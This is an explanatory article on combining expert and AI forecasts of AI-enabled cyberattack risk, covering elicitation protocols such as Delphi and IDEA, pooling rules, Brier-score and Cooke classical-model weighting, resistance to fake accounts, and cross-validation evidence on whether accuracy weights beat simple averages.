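# Weighting forecasters by track record in AI risk estimates, and whether reputation schemes can resist fake accounts and manipulation

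## How many judgements of AI risk become one estimate

Weighting forecasters by track record means giving more weight in a combined forecast to people whose earlier forecasts were more accurate. It is one kind of reputation scheme, a set of rules that gives each participant a standing and uses it to decide how much their judgement counts. Both matter for AI safety because there is no long record of past accidents from which to estimate the danger of a new AI system. Developers, regulators and researchers instead ask for judgements, mostly from people and lately from AI systems as well. These judgements disagree, sometimes by a factor of ten, and somebody has to combine them into one estimate.

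The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on the companies that sign it to model the large-scale risks of their systems. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that nobody has settled who should do this modelling and who should check it. In one arrangement they sketch, developers produce the estimates, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

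Suppose a company wants to release a new model, and a panel must estimate the probability that, within a year of release, criminals use it for a cyberattack that does more than a billion dollars of damage. An engineer on the company's safety team says 2%. An AI model, prompted to reason like a security analyst, returns 5%. An outside reviewer says 30%. Each is an assessor, meaning any person, organisation or AI system that gives a probability or a judgement on a claim. The engineer knows the safeguards best but works for a company that would like a low number. The reviewer has no such employer but may have seen much less of the system. It is hard to tell what the AI model's 5% is based on, and the same company may have made both that model and the one under review. If the regulator's limit is 10%, the release could depend on how the panel combines the three estimates.

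### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

The usual way to collect judgements like these is the Delphi method. Panel members answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then answer again, for two or more rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior member. IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method that grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes it in enough detail for a newcomer to use.

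Each expert investigates the question alone and writes down private estimates. For a quantity, such as the number of gangs that will attack small firms next year, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and then their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. The bounds come first because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For the probability of a single event, the standard protocol drops the confidence question, because experts struggle to say how confident they are in a probability, which is already a degree of belief.

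Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst rescales every interval to a common one, typically 80% or 90%. With best guess B, lowest value L, stated confidence C and common level S, the new lower bound is

B − (B − L) × S/C

and the upper bound works the same way. An expert who guesses 40 gangs, with 20 as the lowest value and 60% confidence, gets a lower bound of about 13 at the 80% level.

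Next, the experts see one another's estimates under codenames and discuss them. A facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower than most of them think. The experts don't have to agree, but the discussion lets them share evidence and find out who has read the question differently. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst separately averages the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds, weighting every expert equally.

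Discussion can correct a plain average that one extreme estimate has distorted. In one of the guide's examples, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a stretch of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of them put it at 0.50 or lower, but the remaining estimate was so large that the first-round average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

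Hemming and colleagues write that the best guide to how well someone will judge is how well that person did on closely related tasks before, and that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor guides. But records of past performance rarely exist when a panel first meets, so they recruit a varied group of ten to twenty people and weight everyone equally. They do this because they lack data, even though they think some experts are better than others, so their practice leaves open the case for weighting by track record.

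### How two studies of AI risk combined their experts

In 2025, a team based mainly at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, applied IDEA to cyberattacks (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*). The study began with a two-hour online pilot using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles (a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for AI systems). The researchers ranked the puzzles by how long the fastest human team had needed for each. For five of the puzzles, they asked experts how likely a criminal group using an AI model would be to succeed in creating malware if that puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. Experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

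Seven experts answered every question, starting from a given figure of 25% for a group without AI help. The averages were 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and 40% to 65% with a model able to solve the hardest tasks. Murray and colleagues took simple means but left out two experts who had misread the question, as conversations after the workshop confirmed. This gave those two a weight of zero, based on the conversations rather than on a score.

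Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) published the full study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, later that year. They modelled nine kinds of attack. For one of these, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, a human panel made estimates alongside five AI "personas". Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached for the panel, nine accepted. The model splits the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack works, and the damage from a successful attack. With ten such factors and five difficulty levels, each expert was asked for 50 sets of estimates per round, all in the four-question format. The experts worked in their own time, met online between rounds, and then revised their estimates.

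*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine the experts' answers into one estimate. A program fits a probability curve to each expert's answer on each factor. It then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, calculates the resulting annual damage, and repeats these steps many times. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time keeps that person's assumptions together. Each of the nine experts is equally likely to be picked, so each contributes about a ninth of the simulated results, regardless of track record.

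Murray and colleagues looked for differences in quality by checking whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average also gave wider ranges, as people should if they take their peers' disagreement seriously. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without having noticed the baseline. Uniform sampling cannot discount such an answer. Murray and colleagues note that their check measures agreement, not accuracy, since the whole panel could be far from the truth. Superforecasters, who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, ran the discussion, but the cybersecurity experts gave the estimates.

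*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much larger panel, 272 experts from 37 countries, on a broader list of 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they said they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw histograms of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

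The published figures are panel means. For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, the mean probability of catastrophic harm within five years was 21.0% (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%), assuming governments and companies carry on as they are. The interval shows how far the mean might shift with a different sample of similar experts, but it does not measure whether such experts tend to be right.

Saeri and colleagues gave no expert extra weight for past accuracy, and they list among the study's limitations that their experts are risk specialists without a forecasting record. They chose specialists because generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They also cite research in which specialists put markedly higher probabilities on extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. If the same is true of these experts, the choice of whom to invite shifted the estimate,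 and weighting everyone equally was not neutral.

### Pools and the Brier score

A pool is the single forecast that comes from combining several. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis on forming beliefs with limited information, sets out the two standard kinds. Write p₁, p₂, … pₙ for the assessors' probabilities and w₁, w₂, … wₙ for their weights, which add up to 1. The linear pool is the weighted average:

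p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead, the log-odds of a probability p being ln(p / (1 − p)):

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

The earlier panel gave forecasts of 2%, 5% and 30%. If each assessor has a weight of one third, the linear pool is (2% + 5% + 30%)/3, or 12.3%. The logarithmic pool averages the three log-odds, −3.89, −2.94 and −0.85, to get −2.56, which converts back to 7.2%. The median, the middle forecast, is 5%. With a limit of 10%, the regulator would block the release if it used the linear pool and allow it if it used the logarithmic pool or the median, even though the forecasts are the same.

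Changing the weights moves the result about as much. The linear pool drops to 9.8% if the engineer gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, and rises to 16.8% if the outside reviewer gets half instead.

Which pool is better depends on the reasons for the assessors' estimates. Log-odds measure strength of evidence, so the logarithmic pool gives the probability someone would hold if their evidence were as strong as the assessors' average. A very low estimate can lower it sharply. If the engineer said 0.1% instead of 2%, the logarithmic pool would fall from 7.2% to 2.7%, while the linear pool would fall only from 12.3% to 11.7%. This sensitivity is useful if the engineer has tested a safeguard that stops such attacks, but not if the low number comes from loyalty to an employer. Neyman reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real data.

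Both pools also fail to account for whether the estimates rest on the same evidence. Suppose two people each see one flip of a coin whose bias is unknown, and both see heads. Each should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the combined answer should also be 2/3. If they watched different flips, they have twice as much evidence and the combined answer should be 3/4, which no average of 2/3 and 2/3 can produce. An organiser who does not know whether the engineer and the AI model drew on the same test report cannot tell which case applies.

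To weight assessors by accuracy, someone first has to measure accuracy. That takes resolved questions, meaning forecasting questions whose outcome is known. The most common measure is the Brier score, which for a yes/no question is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, and lower scores are better. (Neyman negates the score and sums over both outcomes, which doubles its size but ranks forecasters in the same order.) If the billion-dollar attack happens, the engineer scores 0.96, the AI model 0.90 and the reviewer 0.49. If it does not, they score 0.0004, 0.0025 and 0.09.

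Squaring the error gives assessors a reason to report what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.27 by saying 5%. But the score is slow to distinguish between forecasters of rare disasters. When nothing happens, the scores for forecasts of 2% and 5% differ by only about 0.002, so it takes a great many resolved questions to learn which of two cautious assessors is better. An accuracy weight is an assessor's share in the pool, computed from scores like these.

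### Reputation earned and reputation conferred

An assessor can gain a reputation by making forecasts that are later scored against outcomes, or by receiving endorsements. An endorsement is one assessor's statement that another is trustworthy, and it can come long before any outcome is known. EigenTrust, an algorithm developed for file-sharing networks, turns endorsements into reputations by weighting each one in proportion to the endorser's own reputation.

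Neither of the two studies computed reputations, but endorsement already influenced who took part. Saeri and colleagues found their experts partly through professional referrals and by asking participants to nominate colleagues. Hemming and colleagues count such peer recommendation among the poor guides to good judgement, although it is a useful way to find candidates.

Scores against outcomes are better evidence, but they are scarce for AI risk. The panels in the SaferAI studies answered questions about criminals using hypothetical models, and no event next year will settle those questions directly. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that two methods that agree may both be wrong, and that real attack statistics are hard to use as a check because AI capabilities and attacks are changing at the same time. They propose registering predictions before experiments that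 compare how people perform with and without AI help, which would at least yield some resolved questions.

Endorsements are plentiful by comparison and easy to make, which becomes a problem once outsiders can join a panel under names that nobody checks. A sybil is one of several accounts that the same party secretly controls. Suppose the company in the example adds two sybils to the panel, both repeating the engineer's 2%. Under equal weights, the linear pool falls from 12.3% to 8.2%, now below the regulator's limit, and the logarithmic pool falls from 7.2% to 4.3%. The median resists a single extreme forecast, but here it drops to 2%. Accuracy weights would limit this manipulation if new accounts started with no weight, since the sybils would have no scores. Weights based on endorsements would not, because the sybils can vouch for each other the day they join.

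## How past scores are turned into weights

Suppose the panelists judging the new model's cyberattack risk have all answered the same 20 questions, which have since been resolved. Their mean Brier scores are 0.10 for the engineer, 0.15 for the AI model and 0.25 for the outside reviewer, who did no better than someone answering 50% every time. Their forecasts of a billion-dollar attack are still 2%, 5% and 30%, respectively. The engineer should presumably get the most weight, but the scores alone don't determine how much, and researchers have proposed several rules that give quite different weights.

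### Cooke's classical model

The best-known rule for expert panels is the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. It deals with uncertain quantities, such as the number of ransomware attacks next year, and does not use the Brier score. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers: a 5th percentile (the truth should fall below it only one time in twenty), a median and a 95th percentile. The experts also answer calibration questions, whose answers are already known or soon will be, and which are used only to measure the expert. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives ten as the default number of calibration questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer at least 15. In their view, the best ones come from the same field as the main questions and resolve soon after the panel meets,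 for example when a health agency publishes its next vaccination figures.

The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's percentiles are right, the truth lands in these intervals with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst works out the share s of true values that landed in each interval over M calibration questions, and calculates

D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

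D is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they drift apart. The statistical-accuracy score is a p-value, the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would get a D at least this large through bad luck. (The analyst reads it off a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

With ten questions, the best possible result is one true value below the expert's 5th percentile, four in each middle interval and one above the 95th. That gives a D of 0.89 and a score of 0.83. An overconfident expert might have three true values below the 5th percentile, two in each middle interval and three above the 95th. D is then 15.0 and the score is about 0.002. Having four more true values outside the 5th–95th percentile range reduces the score by a factor of more than 400.

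Only large differences between experts' scores mean much. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical answers to ten questions, except that the first expert's median is exactly right on four of them. The first expert scores lower, 0.39 against 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as lying in the interval below it, and the exact hits therefore upset the even split between the two middle intervals. Cooke accepts that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, but argues that most panels have such differences.

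An expert could do well on statistical accuracy with very wide ranges, so the model adds an information score. The analyst takes the full span of the experts' answers and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of this span that interval k covers, the information score for one question is

I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

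On a span from 0 to 100, answers of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1, while answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. The truth plays no part in this except in helping to set the span. The analyst averages the scores over the questions and multiplies the two measures:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the analyst divides each product by the total so that the weights add up to 1. An expert with an accuracy score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55 has a product of 0.46, while one with scores of 0.39 and 1.1 has a product of 0.43, so they get nearly equal weight. Alongside these two, the overconfident expert with an accuracy of 0.002 would get about half a percent of the weight even with an information score of 2.5, and none under a cut-off of 0.05. Accuracy affects the weights much more than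 information does, because accuracy scores within a panel typically differ by several orders of magnitude, while information scores differ by less than a factor of three.

The cut-off is there so that experts get their best long-run score by stating the percentiles they believe. The theory doesn't determine how high it should be. Cooke lists three options: a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, a level low enough to include everyone, or whichever level gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions. The last option typically leaves one or two experts with all the weight. Even a cut-off of 0.05 would give zero weight to 73% of the 322 experts in studies from before 2006. An expert with zero weight can still affect the combined forecast by helping to set the span. In a study of ice sheets and sea-level rise, two experts held all the weight, yet removing a third,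 who had none, cut the combined forecast's accuracy score from 0.7 to 0.3.

Cooke objects to building weights from question-by-question scores like the Brier score. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses scores 0.25 per toss whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, even though the forecasts were plainly off in the second case. This is a problem for judging one forecaster alone, but it matters less for weights, which depend on comparisons between forecasters. If the coin landed heads all 100 times, someone who said 90% on each toss would get a better score of 0.01 per toss.

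The classical model is a poor fit for the three-member panel. Its version for yes/no questions needs many more calibration questions, and hardly anyone has used it. The rules below all take yes/no forecasts.

### Inverse-Brier weights

The simplest of them gives each assessor a weight inversely proportional to their mean Brier score B:

wᵢ = (1/Bᵢ) / (1/B₁ + 1/B₂ + … + 1/Bₙ)

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, traces this kind of rule to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. The reasoning comes from averaging measurements. If several instruments have independent errors that are zero on average, the most precise combination weights each instrument by the inverse of its error variance. The rule here uses the mean Brier score in place of the variance.

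Inverting the panel's scores gives 1/0.10 = 10 for the engineer, 6.7 for the AI model and 4 for the reviewer. Dividing each result by the total gives weights of 48%, 32% and 19%. The linear pool falls from 12.3% under equal weights to 8.4%, below the regulator's 10% limit. A later variant raises the scores to a power k before inverting them. With k = 0 everyone counts equally, and larger values give more weight to the forecasters with the best scores. At k = 2 the pool is 5.6%.

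This rule depends on ratios of scores, which causes trouble with rare disasters. Suppose all 20 questions had been about attacks like this one, the assessors had given the same three forecasts each time, and no attack had happened. The engineer's mean score would beat the AI model's by only 0.002, yet the engineer would get 86% of the weight, six times as much as the AI model, and the pooled forecast would be 2.5%.

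### Exponential weights

Exponential weights respond to differences in total score. They come from online learning, a branch of computer science that studies forecasts made one after another, with the outcome revealed each time. If Lᵢ is an assessor's summed Brier score over all questions so far, then

wᵢ ∝ exp(−η × Lᵢ)

where η, the learning rate, sets how quickly a bad record costs an assessor weight. The panel's totals over 20 questions are 2, 3 and 5. With η = 1/2 the weights are 55%, 33% and 12%, and the pool is 6.4%.

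In the run of 20 quiet questions, exponential weights would penalize worse scores much less than inverse-Brier weights would. The engineer and the AI model would have 42% and 41% of the weight, and the pooled estimate would be 8.0% instead of 2.5%. But with a long record, exponential weights penalize worse scores more. If the three kept their original mean scores over 100 questions, the engineer would have 92% of the weight and the pooled estimate would be 2.2%, while the inverse-Brier estimate would still be 8.4%.

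Exponential weights are attractive mainly because they limit how far the pool can fall behind the best assessor. If an organiser starts N assessors with equal weights, uses a linear pool, and updates the weights after every question with η = 1/2, the pool's total Brier score will exceed the best assessor's by at most 2 ln N, however the questions turn out. The guarantee holds even if assessors are dishonest or the future doesn't resemble the past. The result goes back to work by Vladimir Vovk in 1990, and *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (V'yugin and Trunov, 2021) gives a short proof.

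The proof tracks the total weight W before rescaling. Each of the N assessors starts with weight 1/N, so W starts at 1. After each question, every assessor's weight is multiplied by exp(−b/2), where b is that assessor's Brier score on the question, so W is multiplied by the weighted average of these factors.

Now compare that average with the pool's own factor. As a function of the forecast p, the curve exp(−(p − o)²/2) is concave: it bends downward everywhere between 0 and 1. For such a curve, the value at an average of several points is at least the average of the values at those points. The pool is an average of the forecasts, so

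exp(−(pool's Brier score)/2) ≥ W after the question / W before it

Multiplying these inequalities over all the questions gives

exp(−(pool's total)/2) ≥ final W

The final W includes the best assessor's remaining weight, which is exp(−(best total)/2)/N, so it cannot be smaller than that. Taking logarithms and multiplying by −2 gives

pool's total ≤ best assessor's total + 2 ln N

The concavity step also explains the choice of η. The curve exp(−ηx²) is concave only where 2ηx² is at most 1. The error x can be as large as 1, so η can be no larger than 1/2.

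The guarantee is weak for a panel with 20 resolved questions. With three assessors, the allowance of 2 ln N is 2.2. The engineer's total is 2.0, so the pool's total could be as high as 4.2, not far below the 5.0 from always answering 50%. Over 1,000 questions, the same allowance would be negligible, at about 0.002 per question. It also grows slowly with panel size, reaching only 9.2 with 100 assessors. However, equal starting weights give a larger share to anyone who opens several accounts.

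A sharper version uses η = 2 and replaces the linear pool with

p = 1/2 − (1/(2η)) × ln(A₀/A₁)

where A₀ is the weighted average of exp(−η × Brier score) if the event does not happen, and A₁ is the same average if it does. The allowance falls to (ln N)/2, a quarter of its former size. The engineer would get 88% of the weight, and the combined forecast would be 2.5%. On synthetic data, V'yugin and Trunov found that the two versions had similar total losses, despite the fourfold difference in what theory promises.

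Assessors also skip questions. V'yugin and Trunov treat an absent assessor as if they had repeated the pool's forecast, so an assessor who skips a question neither gains nor loses weight relative to the pool. They used this method to predict electricity demand with 21 models, most of them specialised by season or time of day. An AI risk panel could do the same for a malware specialist who skips questions about bioweapons.

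The guarantee compares the pool with the best single assessor, but a fixed mixture can beat all its members when their errors cancel. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden try to match the best fixed mixture. After each question, their method moves the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the pool's score. Its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions. The best mixture is harder to match than the best assessor, but this bound grows with the number of questions, while the 2 ln N bound is constant.

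### Contribution weights

An assessor's own score says little about what they add to a group. If everyone forecasts well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, their scores will be much alike. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure how much the pool worsens when a person is removed. For a yes/no question, they give the equally weighted pool a score of

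S = 100 − 100 × (pool's Brier score)

A person's contribution is the difference between the pool's score S with and without them, averaged over all the questions they answered. A positive contribution means the pool was better with them. Only people with positive contributions get any weight, in proportion to their contribution.

The equally weighted pool of the three forecasts is 12.3%, and it would be 3.5% without the reviewer's. If no attack happens, the lower figure would have been better, so the reviewer's contribution is −1.4, compared with +1.5 for the engineer and +1.0 for the AI model. If an attack does happen, the reviewer's contribution is +16.3, the engineer's is −8.8 and the AI model's is −6.3. In the reviewer's record, a single attack would outweigh eleven questions where no attack happened.

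To compute these weights, the organiser needs everyone's forecast on every question, not just mean Brier scores such as 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A forecaster with a mediocre record can contribute a lot by being right when most people are wrong, while one who always agrees with the pool contributes nothing, however accurate the pool is. Among 76 economists and other professionals who had made at least ten inflation forecasts for the European Central Bank's survey, 15 scored worse on average than an even spread of probability over the options would have, but still had positive average contributions. They were useful in stretches, which Budescu and Chen take as a sign that their knowledge applied only at some times.

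A forecaster can easily get a positive contribution by luck. Budescu and Chen's first study, which drew on a public forecasting website, used only the 420 of 1,233 people who had answered ten or more questions. About 220 of them had positive contributions. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the rule to a multiyear geopolitical tournament.

### Choosing a small top group

An organiser can also rank the assessors by past score, keep the best few and average their forecasts with equal weight. Unlike contribution weights, this requires only that the scores put people in roughly the right order. It excludes the weakest forecasters, and averaging the rest still cancels some of their errors.

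The ranking can use Brier scores, contributions or any other measure. Budescu and Chen cite earlier work that favours groups of three to six. When they ranked forecasters by contribution in their own inflation data, groups of six did best, and groups of fewer than three did worse than the plain average of the whole panel. The drawback is the sharp cutoff, because one lucky question can move the seventh-ranked person from no weight to a full share.

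Keeping the best two of the three panel members gives a pool of 3.5%. Here are the results so far, all from the same forecasts and the same 20-question record:

| Rule | Engineer | AI model | Reviewer | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 12.3% |
| Inverse-Brier | 48% | 32% | 19% | 8.4% |
| Exponential, η = 1/2 | 55% | 33% | 12% | 6.4% |
| Top two, equal shares | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5% |

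The choice of weighting rule matters about as much as the track record. If the reviewer's mean score had been 0.15 instead of 0.25, a very large improvement, the inverse-Brier pool would have been 10.9% instead of 8.4%. Switching from inverse-Brier to exponential weights moves the pool nearly as far, and switching to the top two forecasters moves it twice as far. An organiser has to choose the rule before seeing the forecasts, because afterwards they could choose a rule for the result it gives.

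### Adjusting for question difficulty

The three panel members answered the same questions, but forecasters usually join at different times and choose questions that interest them, so a mean Brier score partly depends on which questions they answered. If the engineer's 20 questions had been easy, with an average score of 0.05 across assessors, and the reviewer's had been hard, with an average of 0.30, the engineer's 0.10 would be worse than average for those questions and the reviewer's 0.25 would be better.

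The basic remedy is to subtract the average score of everyone who answered the same question. The engineer's adjusted score would be +0.05 and the reviewer's −0.05, which reverses their order. The forecasting site Metaculus has a similar measure, the Peer score, which its *Scores FAQ* defines as a comparison with all the other predictions on a question. If everyone has answered every question, the subtraction doesn't change exponential weights, because it shifts all the totals by the same amount. Some adjusted scores are negative, so the organiser has to add a constant back before using them for inverse-Brier weights.

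Subtracting the average assumes that each question attracted an equally able crowd. *An IRT forecasting model* avoids this assumption by using item response theory, a method from school testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. The model estimates each forecaster's expertise and each event's difficulty together, on one scale, so people get more credit for doing well on questions that strong forecasters did badly on.

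Both methods depend on overlap between the questions that different people answered, and AI systems and humans have often answered few of the same questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two, uses difficulty-adjusted scores. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark's superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while the AI systems now face entirely different ones. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company and has a stake in the comparison, but its point is correct. Without shared questions, the result depends on how well the benchmark estimates difficulty by other means.

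### Shrinkage toward equal weights

Good forecasters' scores often differ only slightly. In early 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, superforecasters led ForecastBench with a Brier score of 0.086, and the best AI systems had 0.103. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, a mean over 20 questions has a standard error of about 0.03, which is about twice the difference between those two scores, so weights computed from such a record would mostly reflect luck.

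Shrinkage limits the damage by mixing the computed weights with equal ones:

new weight = λ × computed weight + (1 − λ)/N

With λ = 1/2, the panel's exponential weights become 44%, 33% and 23%. The linear pool is then 9.4%, halfway between the equally weighted 12.3% and the exponential 6.4%. It makes sense for λ to rise as evidence accumulates. Wang and colleagues describe a Bayesian method that treats the starting assumption as worth a certain number of past observations. Similarly, an organiser could set λ = n/(n + 20), where n is the number of resolved questions. The record would then count for half after 20 questions and for nine-tenths after 180.

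A little shrinkage also helps when the best forecaster changes over time. Under plain exponential weights, a bad early record can push a forecaster's weight so close to zero that it takes a very long time to recover. V'yugin and Trunov tried dividing a fraction of the weight equally among forecasters after every round. They used synthetic data from three models that also served as the forecasters. With a linear pool, dividing 1% of the weight this way cut the total loss by 27%, but dividing 20% raised it by 11%.

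### Why correlated assessors need less joint weight

All these rules except contribution weights and Neyman and Roughgarden's method score each assessor separately, so two people who make the same mistakes each get a full share of the weight.

Bates and Granger's original method took this into account. Let Σ be the table of the assessors' error variances and of the covariances between them. The weights that minimise the expected squared error of the pool are

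w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of ones. Suppose all three panel members are equally accurate, the engineer's and the AI model's errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the reviewer's errors are independent of both. The formula gives the first two 26% each and the reviewer 47%. Together the correlated pair has dropped from two-thirds of the weight to just over half, and the pool rises from 12.3% to 16.1%.

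When the forecasters' records differ, the weights become sensitive to the correlation between their errors. With error variances of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 and the correlation still at 0.8, the engineer gets 69% of the weight, the reviewer 29% and the AI model only 3%, for a pooled estimate of 10.1%. If the correlation rises above about 0.82, the AI model's weight turns negative. Twenty questions are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.80 from one of 0.82, and a panel of nine experts has 36 such correlations to estimate. Wang and colleagues report that, because of this difficulty, methods that ignore correlations have tended to do better in practice than methods that estimate them.

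The classical model has the same weakness. Hanea and Nane describe a defence study in which three experts tied for the best possible accuracy score on 13 calibration questions, but their combined assessment scored worse than each of them alone. Two of the experts' medians had a correlation of 0.55, and dropping one of those two experts restored the score.

An organiser who can't estimate correlations can still group assessors by employer or by source of evidence, and give each group equal weight. If the engineer and the AI model count as one group and the reviewer as another, the linear pool is 16.8%. This takes no statistics, but someone has to know which evidence each assessor relied on.

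## Whether accuracy weights beat a simple average

Accuracy weights nearly always do well on the questions used to set them, because the analyst chose the weights to fit those answers. A fair test compares weighted and equal pools on other questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, ran both kinds of test on 33 expert panels that had used Cooke's classical model. On the original questions, accuracy weights did better than equal weights in 32 panels, with a score typically 3.4 times as high. On held-back questions, they did better in 26 panels, and the typical ratio fell to 1.4.

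### Results from 49 expert panels

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the fair test to 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions on subjects such as volcanoes, food poisoning and aviation safety. They held back about a fifth of each panel's questions at a time. For a panel with ten questions, they computed weights from eight and scored both pools on the other two, repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight, and averaged the results. They used the classical model's own score, which multiplies statistical accuracy by information.

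The weighted pool scored higher than the simple average in 42 of the 49 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in five million times. The geometric mean of the score ratios was 1.63.

The weighted pools' lead came entirely from narrower ranges. Their mean statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equal pools (an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would average 0.5). To lead by a factor of 1.63 despite lower accuracy, they must have had about twice the information, which roughly means ranges half as wide. For someone planning a budget, ranges that narrow are worth a small loss of accuracy. A regulator worried about the worst case may not want that trade, especially since two or three held-back questions per test are too few to reveal moderate overconfidence.

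Accuracy weights also improved single-number forecasts, but less than the choice of averaging method did. In a panel for the US Centers for Disease Control, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled probability curves was close to 200, with or without accuracy weights. Across all the panels, averaging the medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of an equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times as large as taking the median of an accuracy-weighted pool. The weights themselves therefore cut the error by only about 12%. That figure probably overstates their benefit, because the comparison seems to have used weights computed from the same questions used to measure the error.

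Results varied widely from panel to panel. In Colson and Cooke's set, the score ratio on held-back questions ran from 0.44, for a panel on surgical procedures in San Diego, to 7.5, for one on errors by flight crews. The San Diego weights had beaten equal weights on the original questions, so the usual check did not reveal the problem. The ratio depended most on whether the panel included at least one very good expert, and little on the number of experts or questions. Among the 49 panels, the ratio was 2.1 where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 elsewhere.

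The weights themselves could be very unstable. In a 2018 panel on ice sheets and sea-level rise, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions, and weights were calculated for each of the 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version. Seven of the eight had no weight in some versions and all of it in others, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their test therefore supports the method in general and not any particular set of weights, which is of little help to a regulator who has to defend one set of weights for one decision.

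### Clemen's objection and Cooke's reply

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask how well the classical model does on new questions. According to Colson and Cooke, he left out one calibration question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest, and scored the pooled forecast on the missing question. Accuracy weights beat a simple average in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by luck about one time in five. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then repeated the test on more studies and found a significant advantage for accuracy weights with 28 studies, but no significant difference with 40.

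Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting, and he gave an example with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80%, the other at 20%. The coin lands heads exactly half the time, so both have done equally well, each gets half the weight, and the pool correctly says 50%. Now leave out one toss that landed tails. The remaining record has one more head than tails, which makes the first expert look four times as credible. That expert's weight rises to 4/5, and the pool's probability of heads becomes

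(4/5 × 0.8) + (1/5 × 0.2) = 0.68

The pool now gives tails, the actual result, a probability of only 32%. When a head is left out instead, the pool gives heads only 32%, so it does badly on every toss. Over ten tosses, it assigns the results about a hundredth of the probability that the original 50% pool would. Colson and Cooke also report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

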